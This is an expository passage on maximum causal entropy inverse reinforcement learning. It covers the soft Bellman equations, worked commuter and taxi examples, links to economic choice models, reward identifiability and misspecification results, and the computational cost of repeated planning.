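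The 2010 paper also compares the two models on a simulated game of pursuit. Three players move on a 4 by 4 grid, where a move succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 1 depending on the player, and each player likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. In each of six versions of the game, Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. MCE IRL's predictions were consistently better. The simulated players planned with the true odds, so this confirms that the correction matters for demonstrators who know the odds, but it doesn't test whether people do.

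### From a constraint to a reward

MCE IRL starts from the problem of finding the policy with the highest causal entropy H(π) among those whose feature expectation μ(π) equals the demonstrator's, μ(D). The environment model is fixed, so we can choose only the action probabilities in each state. We assume for now that the process ends after a set number of steps and that the policy may depend on time.

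As in the 2008 derivation, each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier:

Λ(π, w) = H(π) + w · (μ(π) − μ(D))

For fixed multipliers w, the term w · μ(D) is constant, so the best policy maximizes the expected total of w · φ(s, a) plus the causal entropy. The multipliers again act as reward weights, with the agent earning a reward of r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) at each step, plus a bonus for choosing unpredictably.

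Gleave and Toyer find this policy by differentiating with respect to all the action probabilities at once. Working backwards from the last decision gives the same answer:

1. At the last decision, in state s, the policy should maximise Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)].
2. A multiplier ν keeps the probabilities adding to one. Setting the slope for each action to zero gives r(s, a) − ln π(a | s) − 1 + ν = 0, so π(a | s) is proportional to exp r(s, a).
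3. Let V(s) be the log of the sum of exp r(s, a) over all actions. Then ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s). Putting this back into line 1 makes every bracket equal to V(s), so V(s) is also the maximum that the policy attains.
4. One decision earlier, an action brings its own reward and then, on average, the value V(s′) of the next state. Call this total Q(s, a). The problem is the same as in line 1 with Q in place of r, and so on back to the start.

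The result is a pair of equations and a policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations, and solving them by repeated passes is called soft value iteration. It differs from ordinary value iteration only in replacing the maximum over actions with the log of a sum of exponentials. This "soft maximum" is at least as large as the best Q, and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. The equations average over next states before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. Gleave and Toyer note that if the process never ends, soft value iteration still converges to a unique answer as long as γ is below 1.

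### A bridge that sometimes opens

Suppose crossing from Bridge to Office takes 5 minutes on nine mornings in ten, and 45 minutes on the tenth, when a ship passes. The average is 9 minutes. The other roads on the commuter's map are unchanged, and the weight is still −0.174 per minute.

| Junction | Q of each road out | V | Probability of each road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | none (destination) | 0 | none |
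| Bridge | to Office: −1.57 | −1.57 | 1 |
| Market | to Office: −2.44; to Bridge: −2.09 | −1.56 | 0.41; 0.59 |
| Home | to Market: −2.25; to Bridge: −3.31 | −1.95 | 0.74; 0.26 |

The model predicts that the commuter will cross the bridge on 69% of mornings, down from 82% when the crossing always took 5 minutes. Under the 2008 formula, the share falls only to 80%. That formula averages exponentials, and the exponential for a 45-minute delay is so small that the ship hardly affects the result. In effect, the formula treats the crossing as taking 5.6 minutes.

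The soft value of Market, −1.56, is higher than the Q-value of either road out of it because the soft value includes an entropy bonus for having two roads to choose between.

After planning with the current weights, the algorithm adjusts them. Running the policy forward from Home gives an expected journey of 17.4 minutes. If the commuter's true average is 17, the gradient is again observed minus expected features, or −0.4, so the learner makes the weight more negative and solves the soft Bellman equations again. This alternation, called dual ascent, stops when the expected and observed averages match.

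Dual ascent needs a justification because, as Gleave and Toyer observe, the original problem is not convex in the policy. The probability of reaching Office by way of Market and Bridge is a product of two action probabilities, which makes the feature constraint nonlinear. Ziebart and colleagues instead optimize over the probabilities of whole action sequences, with each action conditioned only on what came before it. The constraints are then linear and the problem is convex. They also need some policy that gives every action a positive probability to achieve the demonstrator's averages.

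Their paper also extends the worst-case guarantee for maximum entropy to predictions of each action that use only the states and actions so far. Among such predictions, those of the MCE policy have the smallest worst-case log loss. The 2008 treatment of random outcomes has no such guarantee.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

A statistician who had never heard of entropy could start from the soft Bellman policy, treat it as a model of how people choose, and look for the weights that make the demonstrator's actions most probable. For a linear reward, Gleave and Toyer show that she would climb the same gradient. Without discounting, the argument runs as follows:

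1. The log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals r(s, a) plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one.
2. If the outcomes in the data follow the model of the environment, the expected value of the next state can be swapped, on average, for the value of the state that the demonstrator actually reached.
3. Along a path, each state's value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first cancel. The average log-likelihood is the demonstrator's average total reward minus V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, plus a constant.
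4. The slope of the average total reward is μ(D). The slope of V(s₀) is the model's own feature expectation μ(w), so the gradient is μ(D) − μ(w).

(With discounting, the same result holds for a "discounted likelihood" that gives later actions less weight. It no longer adds to one over all paths, so it is not a true probability.)

The assumption in line 2 can fail badly in a small sample. Suppose that on ten mornings the commuter always drives to Market, then takes the bridge on five and the direct road on the other five. She has a 59% chance of meeting no ship in five crossings, and if she meets none, her journeys average 15 minutes. But no policy can average less than 16 minutes over the long run once ship delays are included, so a learner that tries to match the recorded 15 minutes will push the weight towards minus infinity. Maximizing the likelihood of her actions instead gives a finite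 weight of about −0.42.

The two methods agree again once the learner replaces the lucky crossings with average ones. The commuter's choices then imply 17 minutes, and matching that also gives a weight of −0.42. Ziebart and colleagues make the general point that the required averages can always be achieved if the learner computes both sides of the constraint with the same model of the environment.

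The likelihood view also allows rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, such as neural networks. If the reward is any function r_θ(s, a) with adjustable parameters θ, the soft Bellman equations don't change, and the derivative of the reward with respect to θ replaces the features in the likelihood gradient.

But much of the theory no longer applies when the reward is non-linear. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method loses its justification from maximum entropy and feature matching, though it still seems to work well in practice. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee no longer holds either, because there is no fixed list of features whose averages the imitator matches. With a linear reward, V(s₀), the highest achievable total of reward and entropy, is convex because it is a maximum over policies of quantities linear in the weights. The log-likelihood is therefore concave and has no inferior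 local maxima, but with a neural network reward it can have many.

When outcomes are certain, MCE IRL reduces to the 2008 model. Each action's log-probability becomes r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is now the only possible next state. Adding these along a path gives the path's total reward minus V(s₀), so

P(τ | w) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / exp V(s₀)

The partition function Z is the exponential of the starting state's soft value. On the commuter's map, the original backward pass gave Home a Z of 0.2406, and soft value iteration gives it a value of ln 0.2406, or −1.42.

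### Imperfect pilots and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues tested MCE IRL on two further problems, using simulated demonstrators whose goals they knew. The first problem was keeping a helicopter in a hover. They generated five short flights by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, learned a cost function from those flights, and computed the best controller for it. Measured by the true cost, this controller did at least as well as the noisy demonstrator, and often better. The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

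MCE IRL can perform better than its demonstrator because it treats the demonstrator's wobble as noise, and planning with the learned cost leaves that noise out. For this problem, where the cost is a quadratic function of position and control, Ziebart and colleagues show that the new controller is never worse than the demonstrator. This case was favourable because the learner could represent the true cost and the helicopter's dynamics were known.

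In the second problem, a mechanic diagnosed a car that would not start, choosing which parts to test or replace without seeing which had failed. The features were the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The simulation added normally distributed noise to the value of each action, so the mechanic did not follow the soft Bellman policy exactly. MCE IRL still predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. Past frequencies are a weak baseline, but the result suggests that moderate departures from the assumed error pattern do little harm.

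### Shocks the analyst cannot see

Economists derive the same formula without using entropy. In dynamic discrete choice models, people always choose the best option, but they know things the analyst doesn't. One morning the commuter wants to buy bread near Market, and another morning the sun would be in her eyes on the bridge. These considerations add an unobserved amount, called a preference shock, to the value of each road, and she takes the road with the highest total. Her choices look random only because the analyst can't see the shocks.

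The economist John Rust used this idea in 1987 to extend Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust set out the assumptions that give it a convenient form:

- Each shock adds to the reward of one action.
- The shocks are drawn afresh each period and don't affect which state comes next, apart from their effect on the choice.
- They follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side.

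If the Gumbel shocks have mean zero and scale σ, the probability that an action has the highest total is exp(Q/σ) divided by the sum of exp(Q/σ) over all actions. This is the MCE policy. The expected value of the highest total is σ ln Σ exp(Q/σ), which is the soft maximum. The soft Bellman equations follow from these two results, with σ corresponding to the noise level.

The entropy bonus also has a counterpart, which is the average shock in favour of the road the commuter takes. When she takes a road that she chooses with probability π, that shock averages −σ ln π. The average is higher for roads she rarely takes because she needs a large shock to choose them. At Market, with σ equal to 1, it is 0.88 on mornings when she drives directly to Office and 0.53 when she heads for the bridge. Over all mornings the average is 0.68, which is exactly the entropy of her choice.

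Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic" under these assumptions. They fit the same choices equally well, but the randomness means something different in each, which matters when a machine acts on the learned reward. Suppose a self-driving car takes over at Market and always heads for the bridge, the quicker road on average. If the commuter's variation was error, the car saves her about 50 seconds a day. If it reflected preferences that only she could see, the car ignores them, and she loses the equivalent of three minutes a day. No record of her choices can show which model is right, because both assign those choices the same probabilities.

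Rawat and Rust favour the economists' reading because they find it unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. They mention a third interpretation, by the economists Matějka and McKay, in which the entropy term reflects the effort of finding out about the options, but it covers only a single choice. Experiments can test whether people's choices fit the formula at all.

The action-based models behind label bias treat these shocks oddly. They assume that a private shock affects the demonstrator's current choice, but that the demonstrator expects no shocks at later steps. Rawat and Rust describe the soft Q as the internally consistent one because it allows for shocks at every step.

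The economists' assumptions are restrictive, as Rawat and Rust acknowledge. If the commuter's bakery errand lasts a week, her shocks on successive mornings are related, which breaks the second assumption. Normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but they give no simple formula. Economists accept these limits largely to make computation easier. Their standard method, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves the soft Bellman equations for each trial set of parameters and then adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood, much as MCE IRL does. They have also developed several shortcuts that avoid most of the repeated solving.

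### Other entropies and other settings

Maximum causal entropy corrects the treatment of chance, but it doesn't account for overlap between routes. Three equally good paths still get a probability of one third each, even if two of them are nearly the same. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that can bring the probabilities close to 50% for the distinct path and 25% for each of the two similar ones.

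Their remedy replaces the probability inside the entropy's logarithm with a function of it that can vary from state to state. In the version they recommend, the function raises the probability to a power μ, which the learner estimates from features of the state. This gives each junction its own noise level, with a soft value of μ ln Σ exp(Q/μ). If the junction where the two overlapping paths divide has a power of μ and all others have a power of 1, the separate path gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 2^μ). That is one third when μ is 1, as in ordinary MCE IRL, and it approaches one half as μ approaches zero. Mai and colleagues report that the extra flexibility helped recover both rewards and paths more accurately on taxi records and on a grid. However, there are more parameters to estimate, and a noise level that varies from place to place is harder to distinguish from the reward.

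The principle also applies beyond the setting of one demonstrator in a fixed environment. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) present it as a general way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. They also use it to compute equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning to very large populations. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to how the whole population is distributed over the states, not to particular individuals. This distribution could be, for example, the share of computers infected with malware. The learner must find a policy that matches the observed features and keeps the distribution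 steady. Agents' rewards are averaged over an endless future, so there is no discount factor.

Without discounting, a pass of soft value iteration may not shrink the error. Alkır and colleagues restore the shrinkage by assuming that the next-state probabilities share a common part across all current states and actions. If that part totals 0.1, subtracting it leaves probabilities that add to 0.9, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. This lets them prove that their gradient method converges for a very flexible class of rewards. For weighted sums of features, the proof instead recasts the search for weights as a convex problem. In two simulated examples, on malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'. The theory assumes that the population's long-run averages are known, but in practice a learner would have to estimate them from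 a finite record.

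## What proofs say can be recovered

Maximum likelihood finds a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's choices, but other rewards may reproduce them just as well. To find out which, theorists assume that the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman policy exactly and that the observer has watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. If two rewards both produce those probabilities, more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

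### Scale and noise

Choices determine only the ratio of reward to noise, as with the drivers whose fitted weight was −0.30. Someone choosing between options worth 1 and 0 at a noise level of 1 takes the better one 73% of the time. Options worth 2 and 0 at a noise level of 2 give the same percentage.

Sequences of choices work the same way, because the soft-optimal policy depends only on Q/σ, where σ is the noise level. Multiplying σ and all the rewards by the same number multiplies every Q by that number, so Q/σ doesn't change. This holds in any environment, so watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help separate the scale of her rewards from σ if σ is the same in all of them.

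Most of the theorems below assume the noise level is known. Where the reward is recoverable "up to a constant" under that assumption, an observer who doesn't know the noise level can recover it only up to a constant and a scale.

### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity comes from moving reward between the present and the future. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

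r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on reaching s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, so the two cancel after discounting. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this change, called potential shaping, in 1999 and proved that it never affects which policies are optimal.

Potential-based shaping doesn't alter soft-optimal policies either. For example, a taxi driver works at two ranks, Airport and Station, and each hour she either stays or drives to the other. Her discount factor is 0.5 and her noise level is 1. The shaped rewards below use a potential of 2 for Airport and 0 for Station.

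| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Airport | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Leave Airport for Station | 0 | −2 | 0.07 |
| Stay at Station | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Leave Station for Airport | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |

Under the original rewards, the soft values of Airport and Station are 4.15 and 3.00. Shaping subtracts each state's potential from its soft value, giving 2.15 and 3.00, and from the Q of every action available there. The policy depends on Q − V, so it stays the same. For staying at Airport, Q − V is −0.08 both before shaping (4.07 − 4.15) and after (2.07 − 2.15).

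Cao and colleagues prove that there are no other ambiguities when the reward depends only on the state and action. Given a policy π that takes every action with positive probability, they show that each possible value function v goes with exactly one reward:

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observer can choose v freely, and any two reward functions she gets this way differ by potential shaping. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent action probabilities, so n numbers remain undetermined, which matches the one free value of v per state. The theorem assumes that she knows the noise level, the discount factor and the model of the environment.

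Setting v to zero gives r = σ ln π. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any such behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the probabilities π.

Shaping affects predictions once the environment changes. Suppose roadworks close the route to Airport, so that a driver who leaves Station ends up back there an hour later. Both actions now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards affect her choice. The predicted probability that she stays is 73% under the original rewards of 1 and 0, but 50% under the shaped rewards of 1 and 1.

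### A second discount factor or a second environment

The observer could therefore learn more by watching during the roadworks, or by watching a second driver who wants the same things but has a different discount factor. Suppose the second driver ignores the future. She stays at Station 73% of the time and at Airport 88% of the time. Her log-odds of staying are 1 and 2, which equal the differences in immediate reward between staying and leaving.

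The first driver's log-odds of staying at Airport are 2.57. The extra 0.57 must come from future rewards, and it equals half the difference in value between the two ranks, so Airport's value is 1.14 higher than Station's. By the formula above, the reward for waiting an hour is therefore 1 higher at Airport than at Station. All four rewards are now determined up to a constant, which cannot be inferred from choices because it raises every option equally.

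Cao and colleagues prove the general result. They write the formula for two demonstrators with the same reward and set the results equal, which gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. The unknowns are the values of the states to each demonstrator. If the equations leave only a constant free, the reward is determined up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a calculation on the two models of the environment. They stack the transition matrices and discount factors into one matrix and show that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states.

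Two different discount factors in one environment are enough only if the actions lead to sufficiently different next states. The taxi ranks meet this condition. Cao and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and random rewards. Given one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their program reproduced the behaviour almost exactly from each of six starting points but got the reward wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

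They gave the program exact policies, which no real observer has. Drivers with discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 would also satisfy the theorem, but small errors in the estimated probabilities would hide the difference between them. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. The theorem also needs two demonstrators with the same reward, and their behaviour doesn't guarantee that.

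Rolland and colleagues prove that some parts of a reward can't be recovered, however many demonstrators there are, when the environment includes a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, if the driver dislikes rain equally at both ranks, her dislike never affects her choices. An observer can predict those choices without knowing about the dislike, but can't tell from them how much she dislikes rain.

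### Restricting the reward instead

Without a second environment, the observer can assume more about the reward, commonly that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a single policy can then determine the reward up to a constant if the actions' effects vary enough and the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The recovery theorem for adversarial IRL, a neural-network method covered later, relies on a similar restriction.

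The assumption can be checked against behaviour, and the taxi driver's behaviour violates it. Her log-odds of staying at Airport imply that Airport is worth 5.14 more than Station, but her log-odds of staying at Station imply that Airport is worth 0.86 less. A reward that depends only on which rank she is at cannot explain why she prefers to stay at both.

Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust explain that this leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities, so the probabilities determine the remaining rewards. If leaving either rank is worth 0, the driver's other rewards must be 2 and 1. But if drivers have to pay to leave Airport, assuming that leaving is worth 0 gives wrong rewards that fit her behaviour as well as the true ones.

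Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features also narrows the possible rewards, and having fewer features makes the reward easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues add that full identification may be unnecessary. They give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators also produces the best policy in a third environment.

### Which ambiguities matter for which purpose

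Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued what remains ambiguous about the reward for many kinds of data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This adds an ambiguity they call S′-redistribution, in which rewards shift between an action's possible outcomes while their average stays the same.

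For example, the commuter's bridge takes 5 minutes to cross on most mornings and 45 when a ship passes. She would make the same choices if those times were 0 and 90, because the average would still be 9 minutes.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| MCE policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Paths from an MCE policy | The same, plus any change to moves that nobody can reach |
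| Policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Changes to impossible moves only |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of paths | At least rescaling and changes to impossible moves |

In each comparison, a person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones because people make more errors when the two are close in value, so the error rate measures the difference in value. This depends on the errors following the exponential pattern at a known noise level.

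Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Shaping and redistribution never change which policies are optimal in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator. A reward fitted to an MCE policy is therefore good enough for planning in that environment.

A learned reward may be useless in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any average reward once its outcome probabilities have changed there. If ships stop passing, the crossing counts as 5 minutes under one learned reward and as instantaneous under another. This result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Without that dependence, redistribution is impossible, but the learner then records the crossing as a 9-minute average, which is also wrong once the ships have gone.

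### Finite records and worst cases

These theorems assume unlimited data. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues study how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Because many rewards fit the demonstrator's behavior, they choose one as the target, using a least-squares rule that gives more weight to the states and actions the demonstrator visits most.

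Their method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, with a penalty for complexity, and then calculates the reward from it. They prove error bounds that hold with high probability and depend on the length of the record, the noise level and the complexity of the policies considered. The proof allows for dependence between successive observations of one person. They also give a version for cases where the model of the environment is unknown, and its error bound has separate terms for the policy and for the approximations.

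A longer record of demonstrations brings the estimate closer to the chosen target reward, which may not be the demonstrator's own. For example, the original and shaped taxi rewards produce the same policy, so they lead to the same target.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward compatible with the data. The learner specifies the task and a loss for doing it badly, then picks the answer whose largest loss across those rewards is smallest. They call that minimized loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

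Suppose fare tables show only that an hour's waiting pays between 0 and 3 more at Airport than at Station, and someone wants to know the exact difference. The driver's policy does not narrow this range, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1.5, which could be wrong by up to 1.5. For planning at the same two ranks, however, the uninformativeness is zero, because every compatible reward has the same optimal policy.

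This calculation shows how much harm an ambiguity could do, whereas the catalogue by Skalse and colleagues shows only whether it could do any. The calculation can be hard for some tasks. It protects the user only if the true reward is among the compatible ones, and a wrong model of the demonstrator can exclude it.

### Choosing where to watch

If different environments reveal different parts of a reward, the choice of environment affects what a learner can recover. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing environments, with a guarantee. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the soft-optimal policy would respond to a small change in each direction of the reward weights. If the policy doesn't respond to changes in a direction, the learner can't learn that direction from that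 environment, however many demonstrations it collects.

The method starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the environment that would reveal most about the directions in which the weights are still poorly known. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in the worst of the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions the environments can together reveal, rather than on the number of environments.

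The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the MCE policy at a known noise level. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for directions in the reward weights that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term.

In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with the same three goals. A version that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrated paths as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up with the version without the warm-up after about 60 paths. The guarantee covers the full method, which was slower, and Villin and colleagues consider their warm-up too cautious. All the demonstrators were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly.

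The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave open space, an MCE demonstrator moves at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

### Preferences or irrationality

All these results assume a known rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied the case where this rule is unknown in their 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward and the rule, which they call a planner.

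For any reward whatever, some planner produces the observed policy. The taxi driver might be:

- a perfect optimiser whose reward is for doing exactly what she does;
- a perfect minimiser with the negative of that reward;
- someone with no preferences, whose planner outputs the same policy whatever the reward.

Observing more of her behaviour can't rule any of these out, because all three predict the same policy in every situation. But they differ in what a machine should do to help her. A machine that mistook a minimiser for an optimiser would work to bring about what she least wants.

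Preferring the simplest explanation gives no reason to expect a faithful account of a person's biases and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In the simplest pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three explanations above. Each of them is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, while a faithful account could be much longer.

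The "few more lines" depend on the programming language, and a language could in principle make the strange explanations long. But choosing a language for that purpose would itself be making an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which can't be derived from behaviour alone.

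Their argument still leaves inference possible for someone willing to make such assumptions. Economists have long accepted that choices alone can't identify rewards, beliefs and discount factors together, so they make assumptions about some to infer the others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer what servers believed about the effect of each serve, after also restricting the form those beliefs could take.

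The same approach could identify a person's biases on tasks where her goals are known, then use those biases to infer her goals on other tasks. This works only if she makes the same kinds of mistakes on both kinds of task, which experiments can test. People's statements about their own aims are also evidence, but using them requires an assumption about how those statements relate to their preferences.

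### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

MCE IRL avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming the soft Bellman planner, which no real person follows exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which departures from this planner matter. Under their strict test, an error in the assumed planner is harmless if the inferred reward always ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. Under their lenient test, the two rewards need only have the same optimal policies. Both tests assume unlimited data.

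A wrong noise level is the only error that is harmless for MCE IRL on the strict test. If the driver's noise level is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers half the true reward, up to shaping and redistribution, and halving a reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. The scale still matters when using the reward to predict noisy behaviour. Villin and colleagues score their learner by such a noisy policy, and a wrong noise level adds an error to their bound proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is under the assumed model.

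The older action-based model, which has label bias, passes the lenient test with a much wider range of demonstrator mistakes. It infers a reward under which the most frequent action in each state is the best one. It therefore recovers the right optimal policy whenever the demonstrator takes the truly best action most often in each state, whatever the pattern of her mistakes.

MCE IRL handles equal paths better, but it has no such protection. In the earlier example of label bias, a driver who follows the action-based model most often takes the road shared by the two 10-minute paths, but each of those paths gets only 31% of her trips, while the 10.5-minute path gets 38%. From these trips, MCE IRL would estimate that the 10.5-minute path is 12 seconds faster than the others, when it is 30 seconds slower.

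Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor, even on the lenient test, except in trivial environments. Suppose the true factor is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.6. The learner can add 0.6Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without affecting the fit. At the true factor, the 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) part of this doesn't change the best policy, but the remaining 0.1Φ(s′) is a bonus for arriving in s′. If Station has a potential of 100, the bonus for arriving there is 10, and the best policy under the inferred reward sends the driver to Station and keeps her there. A wrong model of the environment causes a similar failure.

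These results describe the worst reward that fits the data. A learner that penalises large weights or has only a few features would be unlikely to choose a potential of 100. The theorem shows that the data don't rule it out, so any protection has to come from the penalty or the limited features.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate found that even tiny departures from the assumed policy can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a driver prefers the left of two roads by 0.01 at a noise level of 1, and so takes it 50.25% of the time. If a habit unrelated to her preferences lowers this to 49.25%, the learner infers that she prefers the right road by 0.03. Their measure of error ignores the scale of the reward, so it counts this as a complete reversal. The mistake hardly matters for her choice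 between these two roads, but it could matter far more if a planner combined the inferred preference with a thousand others distorted by the same habit.

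## The cost of solving the decision problem at every update

Even when a reward is recoverable in principle, computing it can take too long. The gradient that MCE IRL follows is μ(D) − μ(w), the demonstrator's average features minus the model's. The learner computes μ(D) once, from the recorded demonstrations. But μ(w) depends on how a soft-optimal demonstrator would behave under the current weights, so the learner must recompute it after every update. For example, if the learner raises the penalty for tolls, the value of every junction that might lead to a toll road falls, and the predicted drivers turn off many junctions earlier.

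In the standard algorithm, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, the learner solves the full planning problem before each small update to the reward weights. Planning takes nearly all the computing time, so most attempts to speed up the method involve planning less often or less thoroughly.

### Counting the operations

Take a problem with 10,000 states and 5 actions, and count one multiplication with its addition as one operation. In a dense model, any action can lead to any state, so one sweep of value iteration averages over 10,000 next states for each of 50,000 state-action pairs. In a sparse model, each action might lead to only four states. Suppose each plan takes 200 sweeps and fitting the weights takes 500 updates.

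| | Dense model | Four successors per action |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| One plan (200 sweeps) | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| One fit (500 plans) | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time at a billion operations a second | 14 hours | 20 seconds |

The forward passes can add about the same amount. Road networks are sparse because each turn leads onto a single road, so the decision problem on a network of this size can be solved without shortcuts.

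The number of sweeps needed depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, 200 sweeps shrink the starting error by a factor of nearly 30,000, while at 0.99 the same reduction takes about 1,000 sweeps. Rawat and Rust describe an alternative, policy iteration, which computes the exact value of the current policy, improves the policy, and repeats. It needs only a few rounds, but on a dense model each round solves a system of linear equations, and the work grows with the cube of the number of states. One round takes as much computation as 2,000 sweeps when there are 10,000 states, but only as much as 20 sweeps when there are 100. Policy iteration therefore suits small problems with a discount factor close to 1.

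### Continuous problems

Four continuous numbers describe a car's position, heading and speed. To put them in a table, the learner has to divide each into steps. With 100 steps each, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, states, and adding a second car raises the total to 10¹⁶. Richard Bellman, who developed value iteration, called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm avoids the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. If the tolerated error in the values is ε, the work grows at least as fast as 1/((1 − γ)ε) raised to the power 2n + m, where n is the number of continuous state variables and m is the number of continuous controls. For one car with four state variables and two controls, steering and acceleration, the power is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so halving the tolerated error multiplies the worst-case work by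 about 1,000.

Many real problems are easier than the worst case because nearby states have similar values. A neural network can then represent the values with far fewer numbers than a table. The learner adjusts the network until the two sides of the Bellman equation are nearly equal, and the remaining difference is the Bellman error. The error in the values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, a largest Bellman error of 0.1 allows a value error of up to 10. One way to reach this bound is to add 10 to every correct value, which changes no choice.

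Even so, training such a network is a long search in its own right, and the standard algorithm would repeat it at every update.

### Reusing values and limiting the paths

The easiest way to save time is to start each plan from the previous plan's values instead of from zero. Soft value iteration with a discount factor below 1 converges to the same answer from any starting guess, so this loses no accuracy. The time saved depends on how close the old values are to the new answer. At a discount factor of 0.95, starting 100 times closer saves about 90 of the 200 sweeps. The savings grow as the updates get smaller, but the learner still makes 500 plans.

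Another option is to sum over fewer paths. Snoswell and colleagues cap the length of a path at that of the longest demonstration. Padding all paths to the same length makes the running time of their exact algorithm grow linearly with the cap instead of quadratically. On a laptop, padding sped up learning about tenfold on the 16-state version of FrozenLake and about a hundredfold on a 64-state version.

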